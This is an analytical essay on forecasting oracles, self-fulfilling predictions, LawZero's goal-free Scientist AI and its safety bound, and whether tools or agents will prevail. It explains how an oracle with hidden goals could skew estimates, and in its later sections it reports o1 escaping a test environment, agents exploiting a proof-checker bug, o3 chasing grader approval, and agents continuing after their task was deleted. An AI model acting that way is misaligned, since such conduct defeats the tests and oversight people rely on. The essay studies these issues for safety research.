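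The short list does limit how much an oracle can do with one answer. An oracle that can only name a company cannot write an argument for its own release. But this protection weakens if people combine several answers. Five binary digits allow only 32 messages, but two oracles that supply five digits each can together produce 1,024, and a combined message may be dangerous even if each half is harmless. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore want people to check and reward each answer before they ask for the next. Their approach also requires an oracle that optimizes only for the reward for its current answer.

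### Leaving the oracle nothing to choose

Heitzig accepts that people will react to forecasts and tries to prevent the oracle from choosing among the self-consistent ones, which for the bank are 20%, about 53% and 95%. Choosing is an act, and a preference the system acquired in training could influence the choice.

Heitzig's oracle reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and the set has to meet a demanding condition. People who hear a range may fix on part of it, as when an anxious saver hears "20% to 45%" and remembers only the 45%. Let f(C) be the real chance of a run if people adopt the set C as their forecast. Then let Φ(C) contain every real chance that could result if they adopted C or any part of it, including the empty part, which stands for having no forecast:

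Φ(C) = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }

The condition is Φ(C) = C. When an answer meets it, the resulting chance is in the set whatever part of the answer people adopt, and every chance in the set could come about this way.

A weaker condition would require only that the real chance after publication lie in the set. But the set containing only 20% and the set containing only 95% both meet that condition, so the oracle would still have to choose between them. The range from 0% to 100% also meets it, but is useless.

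Several sets may also satisfy the stronger condition, but one of them is always the smallest. This follows from the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which applies to any rule that turns sets into sets so that if A lies inside B, the result for A lies inside the result for B. Φ is such a rule because every part of A is also a part of B.

Let M be the intersection of all sets C for which Φ(C) lies inside C. M lies inside each C, so Φ(M) lies inside Φ(C) and hence inside C. Since this is true of every C, Φ(M) lies inside M. Applying Φ to both sides shows that Φ(Φ(M)) lies inside Φ(M), so Φ(M) is one of the sets C. M therefore lies inside Φ(M), and the two are equal. Any other solution is also one of the sets C, so it contains M.

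The oracle reports M, which is called the *least fixed point* of Φ. M is never empty, because Φ always includes the chance of a run without a forecast. The rule fixes the answer in advance, so the oracle does not choose it.

The oracle's answer for the bank is easy to calculate if it must be an unbroken range and savers meet two conditions. First, as a single printed forecast rises, the chance of a run must change without jumps and never fall, which is true here. Second, savers must react to a printed range as they would to some single figure within it. The calculation starts from 45%, the chance of a run without a forecast. Printing 45% would make the chance 32.5%, printing 32.5% would make it 20%, and printing 20% would leave it at 20%. The oracle therefore reports "20% to 45%".

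Once the newspaper has printed this range, the real chance is somewhere between 20% and 32.5%, so the answer remains correct. But it is vague, and a regulator deciding whether to lend the bank money may need to know which end is closer. Heitzig also describes a more even-handed version that must include every self-consistent forecast. For the bank, it gives 20% to 95%, which is too wide to be much use.

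The calculation also requires knowing how savers would react to answers that nobody has printed. Heitzig suggests that a neural network predict these reactions and a separate program calculate the range from them. But the network's prediction can be tested only for the range that the newspaper printed, and Heitzig lists the predictions for other ranges as an open problem.

Small errors in these estimates can greatly change the answer. If the network estimates the chance without a forecast at 53%, the oracle reports a range of 20% to 53%. If the network estimates it at 54%, the next figures are 55%, 57.5% and about 64%. The sequence climbs to 95%, and the oracle reports a range of 54% to 95%.

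People may also react to the vagueness of a range. In one of Heitzig's examples, ambiguity unsettles a startup founder and pulls the chance of success towards 40%, whatever effect each figure in the range would have had alone. This breaks the assumption about ranges. If the oracle's answer doesn't have to be an unbroken range, the smallest set contains every value from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%.

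Even when the assumptions hold and the estimates are correct, removing the choice doesn't make the answer harmless. If the chance of a run without a forecast is 54%, printing "54% to 95%" raises it to at least 55%, and perhaps to as much as 95%. The forecast influences the outcome without steering it, as it did when the newspaper repeated the previous month's failure rate.

### An oracle with goals of its own

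So far we have assumed that the oracle wants at most a good score. Suppose instead that training has produced an oracle that wants the bank to fail.

If it is a counterfactual oracle, it answers 95%. If one answer in a hundred is erased, the savers see the other 99. Those answers earn zero reward, but that doesn't deter the oracle, because it doesn't care about its reward. Training on the erased answers would penalise the false forecasts and might eventually change the oracle, but with one erasure every eight years, many banks would fail first.

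Armstrong and O'Rourke say that their designs are safe even if the oracle wants to escape. In their model, it wants to escape because escaping brings the highest possible reward. Shutting the oracle down before anyone reads its answer removes that reward, so the design works against an oracle that cares only about the reward for its current answer, but not against one that wants something in the outside world or wants later copies of itself to score well. Two counterfactual oracles with these wider aims could help each other, since people can read one oracle's message while the judge is scoring the other's.

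*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* similarly calls the claim that the designs are safe wrong or misleading, partly because training may not produce a system that tries to minimise its error on the current question alone. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* distinguishes a myopic oracle, which considers only the outcome of the prediction it is making, from one that also considers the effects on its other predictions. The two kinds of oracle can give identical answers if the test questions are unrelated, so test scores may not show which kind training has produced.

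Holtman's design has an advantage here because engineers can read the planning procedure's explicit objective. But the procedure relies on a learned model of the world, and if that model had goals, it could misrepresent what happens when the screen is blank. Heitzig's design has the same weakness. If its network had the goal of making the bank fail, it could report the chance without a forecast as 54% when it was really 53%. The separate program would then apply its rule correctly and produce "54% to 95%", and probably nobody would notice the error of one percentage point.

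Only the low-bandwidth oracle has a safeguard that works whatever the oracle wants. If its list of allowed answers contains only company names, a malicious oracle can only name a company. But the designers have to be sure that every answer on the list is safe, even if the oracle chooses it for the worst possible reason. In the bank example, "run" is not safe, so this design cannot safely answer the newspaper's question.

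The other designs remove an accuracy-seeking system's reason or opportunity to steer, so they need a predictor with no goals of its own. Most older work on oracles tried to confine a system that might already have such goals. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes training a predictor in a way that makes it very unlikely to develop preferences.

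## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in outcomes?

The Scientist AI is the most detailed plan so far for a predictor whose training gives it no goals. Bengio and colleagues proposed it in February 2025 as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. They wanted it to help human scientists, check AI agents' actions before the agents carried them out, and assist research on building even more intelligent AI safely. LawZero revised the design in a March 2026 overview and in a mathematical safety argument that July.

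### Taking away goals

Fornasiere and colleagues regard affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence as the three pillars of agency, and claim that removing any one of them substantially reduces the risk. For example, a highly intelligent system with strong goals but no affordances can't affect the world. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence, limit the affordances and remove the goals.

The plan depends mainly on removing goals, because limiting affordances can't make a useful predictor safe on its own. A system that nobody can consult is useless, and even a single published number can start a bank run. Fornasiere and colleagues call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this standard, a program that sorts X-rays into healthy and diseased has no preference if it is trained with the log score, but it acquires one if engineers count mistakes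 about diseased patients double. The standard therefore covers more than systems with desire-like states, since the second program will label too many patients diseased whatever doctors do with the labels, and so isn't trying to influence anyone. If anything, the standard is stricter than it needs to be.

### Learning who said what

An ordinary language model learns from text by people who had their own purposes and were often wrong. LawZero's remedy is *contextualization*, which turns a claim "X" into "source S asserted X", along with details such as the date. Bengio and colleagues give the example of the Flat Earth Society's claim, on a web page, that the Earth constantly accelerates upwards. The claim is false, but it is true that the society made it. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

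A component called the *Predictor* learns from these records to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its target is the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that results from starting with a prior and updating it correctly on all the data:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement, x is the context of the question, P_0 is the prior and D_n is the dataset of n records.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the prior probability that a certain tea cures colds is 10%, and the company that sells it says it does. The company would say so with 95% probability if the claim were true and 90% if it were false. The posterior is then 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.81), or about 10.5%. If the claim came instead from a laboratory that would make it 80% of the time if the tea worked and 5% of the time if it didn't, the posterior would be 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. A language model trained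 on a thousand of the company's advertisements gets better at praising the tea, whereas the Predictor mostly learns how the company advertises.

The *Explainer* proposes hidden causes for what the records contain, such as the company's wish to sell tea. Whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the candidates. The Predictor must then estimate whether X is true, even in fields where the data contain few plain facts. The Explainer can also help answer questions, for example by proposing a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The Predictor would become more confident in the conjecture if the steps held up. Fornasiere and colleagues, who call this component the generator, don't require it to be neutral. They think a misleading argument does no harm if the Predictor judges it accurately.

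If researchers ask a language model for a brilliant research paper, the most likely author may be a deceptive AI. This arrangement avoids that danger because researchers ask the Predictor whether a claim is true instead of what an author would write next. But the Predictor still has to understand agents to explain what they write. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could also do ordinary next-word prediction if asked how probable each possible next word in a text is. Contextualization therefore changes the Predictor's answers to factual questions but doesn't remove its ability to imitate people on request.

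### Consequence invariance

A predictor can also acquire a stake in events through the scoring of its predictions. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares this to a footballer on Brazil's team who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game.

*Consequence invariance* is meant to prevent this. It requires that no training signal ever depend on the downstream effects of deploying the system's predictions. That rules out several common methods:

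- reinforcement learning in which the reward depends on what an answer leads to, including whether it pleases a user;
- updating the Predictor during training on the errors of its own published forecasts;
- choosing among saved versions of the Predictor by how well their forecasts did after release;
- training the Predictor to reduce errors that it expects to make later, since it could then give answers that make later questions easier.

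The company that trained twenty forecasters and kept the most profitable one would break the third rule.

The Predictor may still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Engineers may also add what happened after a forecast to the data for a later training run. Forecasts can then influence future data, as when the newspaper repeated last month's failure rate, but nothing rewards the Predictor for exploiting this. Bengio and colleagues also forbid using the results of deployment to select future Predictors. A company with paying customers would find this rule hard to follow, because it would have to ignore which earlier versions sold well.

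The July paper also gives a mathematical definition. Let σ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such reshuffling,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In other words, when two futures are equally likely and alike in structure, the predictor has to treat them alike.

In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves one step up or down at every tick. The chance of a step up equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is therefore correct, so a predictor could steer the counter toward any number without losing accuracy. To reach +5, it would forecast a 75% chance of a step up whenever the counter was below 5, and 25% whenever it was above. But one permitted reshuffling mirrors the counter, swapping up with down and +3 with −3.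 A consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at +3 must therefore forecast 25% at −3. The predictor steering toward +5 forecasts 75% at both, so it is not consequence-invariant.

The definition does not rule out a predictor that always pushes the counter back to zero, because that behaviour is its own mirror image. It probably doesn't protect the newspaper's bank either. A run on the bank and a quiet month differ in probability and consequences, so it is hard to see what reshuffling could swap them. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, and leave that question open. The bank's protection therefore comes more from the list of forbidden methods than from the formal definition.

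### Published forecasts as interventions

The 2025 proposal dealt with self-fulfilling forecasts much as a counterfactual oracle does, by having the system predict what would happen if it didn't exist or had no effect. For the bank, this gives a forecast of 45%, which is wrong once savers read it.

The 2026 design treats a published forecast as an *intervention*, something done to the world from outside. Learning that a good forecaster had printed 95% would be evidence that the bank was already in trouble. If someone sets the printed figure to 95%, it changes only how savers react and isn't evidence about the bank's past. The Predictor therefore has to answer a separate question for each figure. If the newspaper prints 60%, the chance of a run is 70%, and if it prints 20%, the chance is 20%. Each question has one right answer, so the Predictor has nothing to choose. Fornasiere and colleagues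 say making these answers accurate is still an open problem.

The scaffold, which is ordinary code, then decides what to publish. It looks for a self-consistent forecast q:

q = Q(run | do(publish q))

The notation "do" marks an intervention. For the bank, the solutions are again 20%, about 53% and 95%, and the scaffold has to choose one using a rule that people can read and audit.

One permitted rule is to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted risk of harm. Before releasing anything, the system also applies a *guardrail*, which uses the Predictor to compare the risk of releasing an answer with the risk of withholding it. The guardrail measures risk in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose the designers name a bank run as the harm. Compared with printing nothing, printing 95% raises the log-odds of a run by about 3.1, printing 53% raises them by about 0.33, and printing 20% lowers them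 by about 1.2. With a threshold of 0.1, the system would release only the 20% forecast.

LawZero gives an example in which an answer would be accurate but dangerous. A user asks whether certain steps will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they will, but the guardrail estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm. The system therefore returns a symbol meaning "no prediction".

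By the earlier definition, a system that prints 20% because this keeps savers calm is steering them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the scaffold is sensitive to consequences, but its preference is in a rule people wrote and can inspect. Heitzig's oracle avoids the choice by reporting a range.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least committal forecast. For the bank, this would presumably be 53%, the figure closest to even odds. Printing that forecast would make a run more likely than printing nothing, so a rule that ignores consequences isn't automatically safer.

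### The safety bound

Even with these restrictions, training might happen to produce a Predictor that causes harm. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if, behind its guardrail, its answers would still raise the log-odds of a named harm by more than a set amount, compared with a system that never answered. They group Predictors into bands with similar training error and prove that

P(training yields a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

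R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when their internal numbers are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. The following numbers are invented.

| Training error | Dangerous share before training | Increase through training | Dangerous share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
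| High | 1 in a billion | 10 times | 1 in 100 million |
| Medium | 3 in a billion | 50 times | 15 in 100 million |
| Low | 2 in a billion | 1,000 times | 2 in a million |

R_shell is 3 in a billion (middle row) and C_bad is 1,000 (bottom row), so the bound is their product, 3 in a million. The dangerous share is at most 3 in a million in every band a trained Predictor could end up in, so the overall probability of getting a dangerous one is also at most 3 in a million. If C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 3, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1.

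The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) compares this with the board game Go. If about one move in a hundred is good enough and a player needs a hundred such moves, random play wins with a probability of 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The July paper applies similar reasoning to a guardrail for a mental health chatbot. To harm 100 users gradually, the guardrail might have to misjudge 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of Predictors in a band make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, only a fraction of 10^−20,000 of those Predictors make all 10,000 mistakes.

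Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is illustrative and that their theorem doesn't assume independence, which matters because a neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. If a Predictor had wrongly learned that flattery never hurts anyone, it might approve all 10,000 replies because of that one error. The share of dangerous Predictors could then be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues concede a version of this point in an appendix, where they say that dangerous Predictors can stop being rare if the harmful errors barely affect training error.

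The Go comparison also shows why rarity alone is not enough. Random networks practically never play Go well, yet training produces excellent players because it rewards winning. So the argument depends heavily on C_bad. Consequence invariance matters here because, if no signal rewards harmful effects, training doesn't directly favor the few Predictors that produce them. I find this the most convincing part of the case, although it doesn't rule out an accidental link between what makes a Predictor accurate and what makes it dangerous.

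Neither factor can be calculated at present. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching for dangerous Predictors within narrow bands of training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though the claim could still be false if the search found none. The bands with the lowest error matter most and would be the hardest to sample, because a network with random internal numbers almost never predicts well.

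### What is proved and what is assumed

Besides the inequality, Bengio and colleagues prove that the Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant. They also prove that as the Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions people ask, answers that are much more confident than the evidence warrants become vanishingly rare. A simpler result is that if the Predictor matches the posterior at the end of training, the system is safe whatever the value of C_bad, provided that the guardrail would work with perfect estimates.

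Bengio and colleagues argue for the remaining steps without proving them. These include the claims that both factors in the bound are small and that the Predictor will learn to use factual statements with their ordinary meaning. The prior and the data must also be neutral, meaning that nobody has chosen them to make the posterior itself cause harm. Bengio and colleagues expect that engineers can build a training objective that meets the formal definition of consequence invariance, but they have not yet built one.

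The condition on the guardrail is also a demanding assumption. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, so it can miss small risks that accumulate. Suppose fifty answers each raise the log-odds of some harm by 0.09. A threshold of 0.1 would let all of them through. If the effects add up, they could raise the probability of the harm from, say, 1% to about 48%. Bengio and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest giving the whole deployment a fixed risk budget, but leave the details for later.

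### Hidden goals and hidden knowledge

A network trained for accuracy might still contain an inner optimiser with a goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues reply that, to get a harmful plan past the guardrail, an inner optimiser would have to produce the same rare pattern of underestimated risks as any other dangerous Predictor, and training would penalise those errors whatever their source. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out.

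This is a reasonable reply to the idea that training would reward scheming. It is weaker as an argument that scheming would be rare, because an inner optimiser could be the common cause of thousands of coordinated errors. Such an optimiser could also behave well on the training questions and make errors only on others. The paper counts that as a deviation from the posterior, but training does not penalise deviations on questions it never samples. Bengio and colleagues therefore require training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, which would help only if the sampled questions resembled those that matter later.

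Christiano and colleagues raised the related problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. A system may have information that its answers don't reveal. For example, a Predictor might infer that a new drug damages the liver but, when asked, answer as a typical doctor would. Contextualization is supposed to prevent this by giving "the drug is safe" and "a doctor said the drug is safe" different forms. The Explainer also has to state its reasons in words, and the Predictor has to assign them consistent probabilities.

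Bengio presented this as a partial solution in his 2025 talk. He argued that a Predictor with enough data and computing power may withhold what it knows, but people can trust it when it is confident. Future harm is usually uncertain, so he would ask the Predictor about its probability. Whether the posterior probability of an accident lies between 0.90 and 0.95 has a definite answer, even if nobody can say whether the accident will happen. If the Predictor can't confidently put the risk below a safe limit, the guardrail should block the action.

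When an audience member asked which part would be hardest, Bengio said the meaning of the hidden variables might drift. "X is true" might come to mean something like "a careful expert would accept X". The July paper argues that a wrong meaning would fit the whole body of evidence less well, because the same statement has to agree with measurements, translations and contradictions across many fields. That should catch crude errors. But experts are usually right, so the two meanings would differ mainly on dangers that experts overlook, which is where a guardrail would be most valuable. The paper acknowledges that some knowledge inside the network may never be expressible in words.

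### Does a goal-free description show anything?

Bengio and Fornasiere both compare the Scientist AI with the laws of physics, which predict what happens without preferring any outcome. But a perfect physical simulation of a hungry fox would describe the movement of every particle without mentioning hunger, and the simulated fox would still chase a rabbit. One can describe almost any system without mentioning its goals, and one can fit a utility function to any behaviour, so neither kind of description shows whether the system has a desire-like state.

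LawZero can answer that its case doesn't rest on the physics comparison, which shows only that prediction without preference is possible. It claims that the Predictor's answers depend on the evidence and not on what the answers would bring about. Engineers can test this as they would test the thermometer on the chemical tank, by changing only the consequences. The claim would be false if the Predictor's estimate for a given printed forecast changed because one outcome had become more useful to it.

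A Predictor could pass this test while simulating agents with strong goals. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior may contain models of malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself. If the evidence suggested such an agent was at work, an honest Predictor would assign a higher probability to the harm it might cause, and the guardrail would become stricter. This seems right as long as people ask for facts and nothing carries out the simulated agent's plans.

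### What the safety case leaves out

The safety argument covers only goals that arise within the Predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument doesn't by itself cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues also set aside attacks through misleading questions and deployments in which several Predictors interact. They measure danger by the ideal posterior's estimates, so the guarantee also doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal.

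They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. In an emergency ward, silence could be more dangerous than answering, and the threshold would need a separate analysis. People also have to decide what counts as harm. The July paper acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but says a rougher one is enough for the guardrail.

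The guarantee's exclusion of agents matters most in practice. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that the guarantee no longer holds once someone adds a scaffold, and that preventing this is a matter of governance, not a property of the system. The concession it quotes about how easily scaffolding supplies goals matches a passage by Fornasiere and colleagues about ordinary language models, but the objection still applies to the Scientist AI, because a single line of code that picks the action with the best forecast would work with its Predictor too.

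Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict public access for this reason. Users could ask only factual questions, not questions about how an agent would behave, such as what an expert chemist would do to make an illegal drug. These restrictions would have to hold against everyone with access, including the operator's staff. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one component of a safe system and recommends surrounding it with independent checks and operational controls. LawZero is now researching extensions that act as agents, which will need a further safety case.

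### What exists so far

By late 2026, LawZero had published the design and the safety argument, but apparently no test results from a trained Predictor. The July paper specifies what contextualization must achieve but doesn't give a complete algorithm. It also calls for Predictors to be trained from scratch on contextualized data, so results from existing language models can't be assumed to apply to them. The paper suggests that retraining an existing model with its method could provide early evidence. The experimental paper on LawZero's research page is about whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their internal activity, which is a separate question.

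Money and computing power are now less of an obstacle. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating the main components at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's November essay *How to keep AI in check?*, which supports the project, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The Scientist AI will first serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI systems.

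## Are systems without goals safer than agents, and can they do the same work?

Suppose a water company wants to lose less water to leaks. It could install a pure oracle, which answers factual questions such as how likely a pipe is to burst this year. It could use a tool that proposes plans, such as a repair schedule for the engineers to approve. It could let an agent open and close valves by itself, with a predictor as a guardrail to block any change that is too likely to cause harm. Or it could run the agent without a guardrail.

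### Four designs and their risks

Any of these systems could do harm by pursuing goals of its own. If training rewarded it for low leak readings, it might find a way to switch off the sensors. The engineers could also follow harmful advice in good faith. For example, they might shut a water main because the system's plan left out that the drop in pressure would draw dirty water into a hospital's pipes. Someone else might misuse the system to find out how to cut off a district's water. Finally, because the system is usually right, the engineers may stop checking its advice and lose the judgement they need to notice such problems.

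The table assumes that the oracle, the tool and the guardrail really have no desire-like states.

| Risk | Pure oracle | Tool that proposes plans | Agent with a predictor as guardrail | Full agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system's own goals | None | None, though its search may favour strange plans | The agent may have them, and the guardrail stops only the harm it recognises | Present if training produced them |
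| Harmful advice followed in good faith | Wrong or misunderstood forecasts | Plans with side effects that nobody mentions | A mistaken verdict of "safe" | The agent carries out its own mistakes |
| Misuse | Supplies dangerous facts | Supplies complete plans | Lower while the operator keeps the guardrail on | Supplies plans and does the work |
| Loss of human judgement | People stop checking forecasts | People approve plans unread | People rely on the guardrail and stop watching | People take no part in most decisions |

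The absence of desire-like states eliminates only the risk from the system's own goals. A system without them wouldn't deceive anyone deliberately, but it could still mistakenly recommend the plan that contaminates the hospital's water. The engineers' judgement could also still decline, and may decline further if they trust the system more because it has no motives.

Having no goals could make a system easier to misuse. An agent trained to protect people might refuse to help cut off a district's water. A pure predictor has no goal that would lead it to refuse, so people have to add a rule that withholds the answer.

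The company also has to make sure that its oracle is not an agent. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) explains that the caller gets a response whether the system is a simple model or an agent that breaks the goal into parts, acts on its surroundings, checks the outcome and tries again. If the water company asks an agent which pipe is leaking, the agent might close a few valves to find out.

### Tools as the default

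People have argued for over a decade about whether companies would settle for oracles and tools. *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online post, traces the debate to Karnofsky's 2012 essay. Karnofsky thought a tool "ought to be our default picture of how AGI will work", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. One of his reasons was that most software already suggested actions and left people to carry them out.

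Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that finding very good plans is dangerous in itself. A route planner can't check every possible route, so it takes shortcuts, and its answer depends partly on those shortcuts. A general planner would do the same on a much larger scale. Yudkowsky gave the example of the Rubik's Cube, where computer scientists needed decades of original research to find a method that solves any position in at most 20 moves. A tool that outdid them at such problems would have to invent new methods and write its own code, so it would have formidable abilities before anyone carried out one of its plans.

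People may also be unable to check the plan. If the tool gives them a DNA sequence and says that the resulting protein cures cancer, they may have to trust the answer. Requiring plans that people can understand creates another problem, because the tool then has to choose explanations by their effect on the reader. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool answers that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

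A tool could even recommend that it be turned into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses the best resources available, and that one of these is the AI itself. If the water company asked its tool how to reduce leaks, the tool might propose that it take control of the valves. It could propose this without wanting control, because the plan only has to score well.

These are strong objections to calling a tool safe, but they don't show that a tool has goals of its own. The lie to the patient would be useful only to a program that picks messages for their effect on the reader.

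Yudkowsky's picture of software has held up better than Karnofsky's. Yudkowsky pointed out that computers reallocate memory and factory robots move without human approval. For a few years, chatbots did look like Karnofsky's default, since they gave answers and left people to act on them. But *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or building agents by 2025. Exploring agents is a weaker commitment than building them, but agents had clearly become the product that companies wanted to build.

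Whether people must take an AI's answers on faith depends on the subject. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions that AI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them written in Lean. A computer can check every step of a proof written in this language, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it. A pipe repair schedule can't be checked this way, because its success depends on the condition of pipes that no one has dug up yet.

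### Why agents might win

The independent researcher Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that tools would lose to agents in two ways, the first of which is economic. Customers want to get to their destination, not just receive advice about the route. Having a person approve each step also limits the speed of the whole process. If human approval takes up half the time in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

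Human approval may not even add safety for long. In "advanced chess", people play with the help of a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players left most of the work to programs and chose among their suggestions. Gwern reports that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

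Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a pipeline has 1,024 sections and one of them leaks. A pressure test at any joint shows whether the leak is upstream or downstream. An agent that picks each joint after seeing the last result can halve the possibilities every time and find the leak in ten tests. Someone who had to choose all the joints in advance would need to test all 1,023 to be sure of finding it.

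But an oracle could do nearly as well here. After each test, it could name the most informative joint to test next, and an engineer could run that test. The company would still need only ten tests, and would lose only the time spent waiting for the engineer. Gwern's argument is more convincing when a system needs millions of attempts, as AlphaZero did when it learned chess by playing against itself. It is weaker where Gwern counts a network's choice of which part of an input to focus on as a kind of action, because that choice happens inside the computation and needn't involve any preference about the outside world.

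The economic forecast has been largely right. The forecast about intelligence is harder to judge, because language models gained much of their general ability by predicting fixed text, which involves almost no acting, but later training with rewards made them much better at completing tasks.

### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected AI to develop as a large collection of services, such as translating, driving or designing spacecraft, plus the service of developing new services. Many researchers had instead imagined a single agent that improved itself until it could do everything. Drexler thought some services would be agents, but no single system would need every skill or a goal covering the whole world. He concluded that general, self-modifying agents offered "no compelling value".

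He also thought Gwern's economic argument had a limit. Competition will push people to hand control to AI where seconds matter, as in missile defence or financial trading. But people have time to think about strategic decisions, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. The water company might therefore let software close a valve when a main bursts at night, but leave the decision to build a reservoir to its directors.

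Drexler did not think this made AI safe. He warned that services could help criminals, that companies could build addictive products that please the people they harm, and that connected services might start to behave like an agent even though none was designed as one.

His technical picture has not held up well. One general model can now translate, write code and plan a project, depending on the prompt. But he was closer to the truth about how people use AI. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of the goals for today's agents, which then work out the intermediate steps. In 2026, for instance, the engineer Jarred Sumner decided to have Bun, a program of about half a million lines, rewritten in another programming language. Anthropic's model Claude, acting as an agent under Sumner's supervision, did the work in less than two weeks.

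The boundary between tactics and strategy is less firm than Drexler's examples suggest, because many small decisions can settle a large one before it reaches the board. If an agent sends water through the northern mains every night for a year, those pipes will wear out first, and the directors will have to replace them.

### Does a long task require wanting?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a deeper reason to expect agents. He argued in 2023 that being able to complete long, difficult tasks is more or less the same thing as tending to act as if one wants something. Long projects run into unforeseen obstacles. A system that switched to a new target at each obstacle would never finish, so one that reliably finishes must keep returning to its original target.

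Soares calls this wanting in a behavioural sense and makes no claim about feelings or internal states. No one would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but we might say it of one that threw out the oranges someone had put in, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. He adds that the target needn't be what the developers trained for or what the user asked for. If it is something else, a person who tries to switch the system off becomes another obstacle to reaching it.

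Paul Christiano replied that a system can be good at finding ways to achieve X without wanting X. If someone asks it how to achieve Y instead, it may plan for Y just as well. Unexpected events don't change this, because someone can describe the new situation and ask again. If "wanting" only means being good at finding ways to achieve something, people can change what the system wants by changing the prompt. The usual arguments about AI risk require a stronger kind of wanting, in which the system has a goal that people can't easily change and that leads it to undermine their tests. Christiano thinks Soares's argument is persuasive largely because it switches between these two meanings.

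Suppose that every morning, a short program sends a model the state of the water network and prompts it for the best next step towards fewer leaks. The model remembers nothing from the day before. But Soares is right that the whole system persists through months of broken pumps and staff shortages, so it wants fewer leaks in his sense. If an engineer replaces "fewer leaks" with "lower electricity bills", the next morning's plan will be about electricity and nothing in the system will resist the change, so Christiano is right that the model doesn't hold the goal.

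Soares's defenders reply that Christiano's examples show only that a system can pursue X without wanting X in particular. They say it may still have to want *something* to answer hard questions well. Depending on its training, the system could want only to meet a standard for good answers, or it could have a preference about the world.

Current agents provide some evidence for each side. The Bun rewrite shows that an agent can persist through a large project towards a target a person assigned. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, cites an earlier case in which OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This was wanting in the behavioural sense, and o1 got past the obstacle in a way its testers hadn't planned, but it was still working on the task they had given it.

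Other cases fit Soares's warning about targets better. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents got stuck, one found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it swap a problem for a trivial one. Other agents then used the trick on other unsolved problems. They had kept going despite the obstacle, but they now pursued the checker's approval instead of valid proofs. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, so the agents didn't all respond to difficulty in the same way.

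Højmark and colleagues' work on o3 supports the same conclusion. The late version of the model pursued its grader's approval across different tasks, whatever the prompt asked for, and changing the prompt would not remove such a preference. The prompt also had less control than Christiano's argument requires in the experiments where researchers deleted an agent's task and the agent carried on anyway, although habit could explain that result.

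So long tasks seem to require a system that persists, as Soares says, but the model inside it doesn't need a lasting goal. Companies train models with rewards to make them persist, and this training can add a preference for passing the tests that determine the reward. A good way to measure that preference would be to change an agent's assignment halfway through a week of work. If the prompt supplies the whole goal, the agent should immediately drop the old task and any effort to protect the work it has already done.

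### The incidents of 2026

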